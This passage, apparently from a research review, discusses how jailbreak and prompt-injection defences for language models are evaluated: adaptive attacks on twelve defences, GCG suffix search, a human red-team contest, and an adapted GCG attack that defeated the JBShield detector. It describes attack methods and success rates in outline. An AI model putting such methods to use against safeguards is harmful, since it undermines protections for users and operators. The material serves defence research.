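GCG's failure is less informative because GCG is not a reliable search method. Carlini and colleagues tested its predecessor, ARCA, on problems with known solutions, and it missed most of the solutions. *Claudini* found that tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss considerably, so a test with default settings may understate even what GCG can do.

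In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some defences were meant to stop harmful requests from users and others to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model reads while doing a task. The defences included protective instructions, extra training, separate detectors and hidden tests of whether an input had changed the model's behaviour.

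Nasr and colleagues ran GCG, a greedy suffix search, on only one of the 12 defences. It succeeded 96% of the time, but they call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. For the other defences, they used reinforcement learning, an automated search guided by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

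The comparison somewhat favours people, because many participants attempted each scenario and the search had only one run. Among the participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%. Still, the group result shows that an attack can be possible even when an automated attack fails.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how the detectors affect ordinary use. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either of two detectors. One of those two was among the harder defences to defeat, with an attack success rate of 71%. They doubt it would stay as hard to defeat if its developers reduced its false alarms to a practical level.

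Some of the defences used adversarial training, but on examples prepared beforehand. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on fixed or weak attacks failed against stronger ones. They argue that training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks as the model changes, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

#### When designers attack their own defence

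Testing a defence with an adaptive attack doesn't show that the defence is robust if the attack is poor. JBShield examines a model's hidden states for signs of harmful content and of a jailbreak, and blocks a prompt that shows both. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), JBShield's designers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, even for versions of GCG that they had modified to target the defence.

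Derya and Sunar adapted GCG differently and reached an average success rate of 46% against the detector across five settings. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not stop the attack. The original 0% therefore depended on which attacks the detector's designers had tried. The same could be true of TrapSuffix, since its designers also designed the long runs.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares signals from several layers and token positions. They attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, and their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and used 13 times as much computation. This is better evidence than a result from ordinary GCG, but again the designers ran the test themselves.

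#### Is a more expensive attack good enough?

Jain and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. GCG already needs so much computation that it limits what a realistic attacker can do, and they say that a defence that greatly increases the computation needed "is of value". They also consider complete robustness against a white-box attacker too high a standard in many situations. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, and then doesn't need a suffix. The more relevant attacker for a commercial model can't see the weights or the full details of its defences.

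Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They therefore assume an attacker with ample computation, as security researchers usually do. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, since much of cryptography does, but only if that amount is more than current technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

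By this standard, a 13-fold increase is small, since an attack that took one hour would take 13. But a lower success rate also increases the computation needed for each success. If the 13-fold figure is relative to the attack on JBShield, each success against Derya and Sunar's replacement takes about 85 times as much computation as before. That could deter someone who wants many harmful answers with little computation, though probably not someone with a lot of computing power and one important target.

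A defence that slows attacks down also has to slow down the most efficient one. Nasr and colleagues' automated search took a median of 13 to 110 queries per successful run against the agents they tested, depending on the model and defence. Making GCG run for thousands of extra steps would not slow down an attacker who can use such a search instead.
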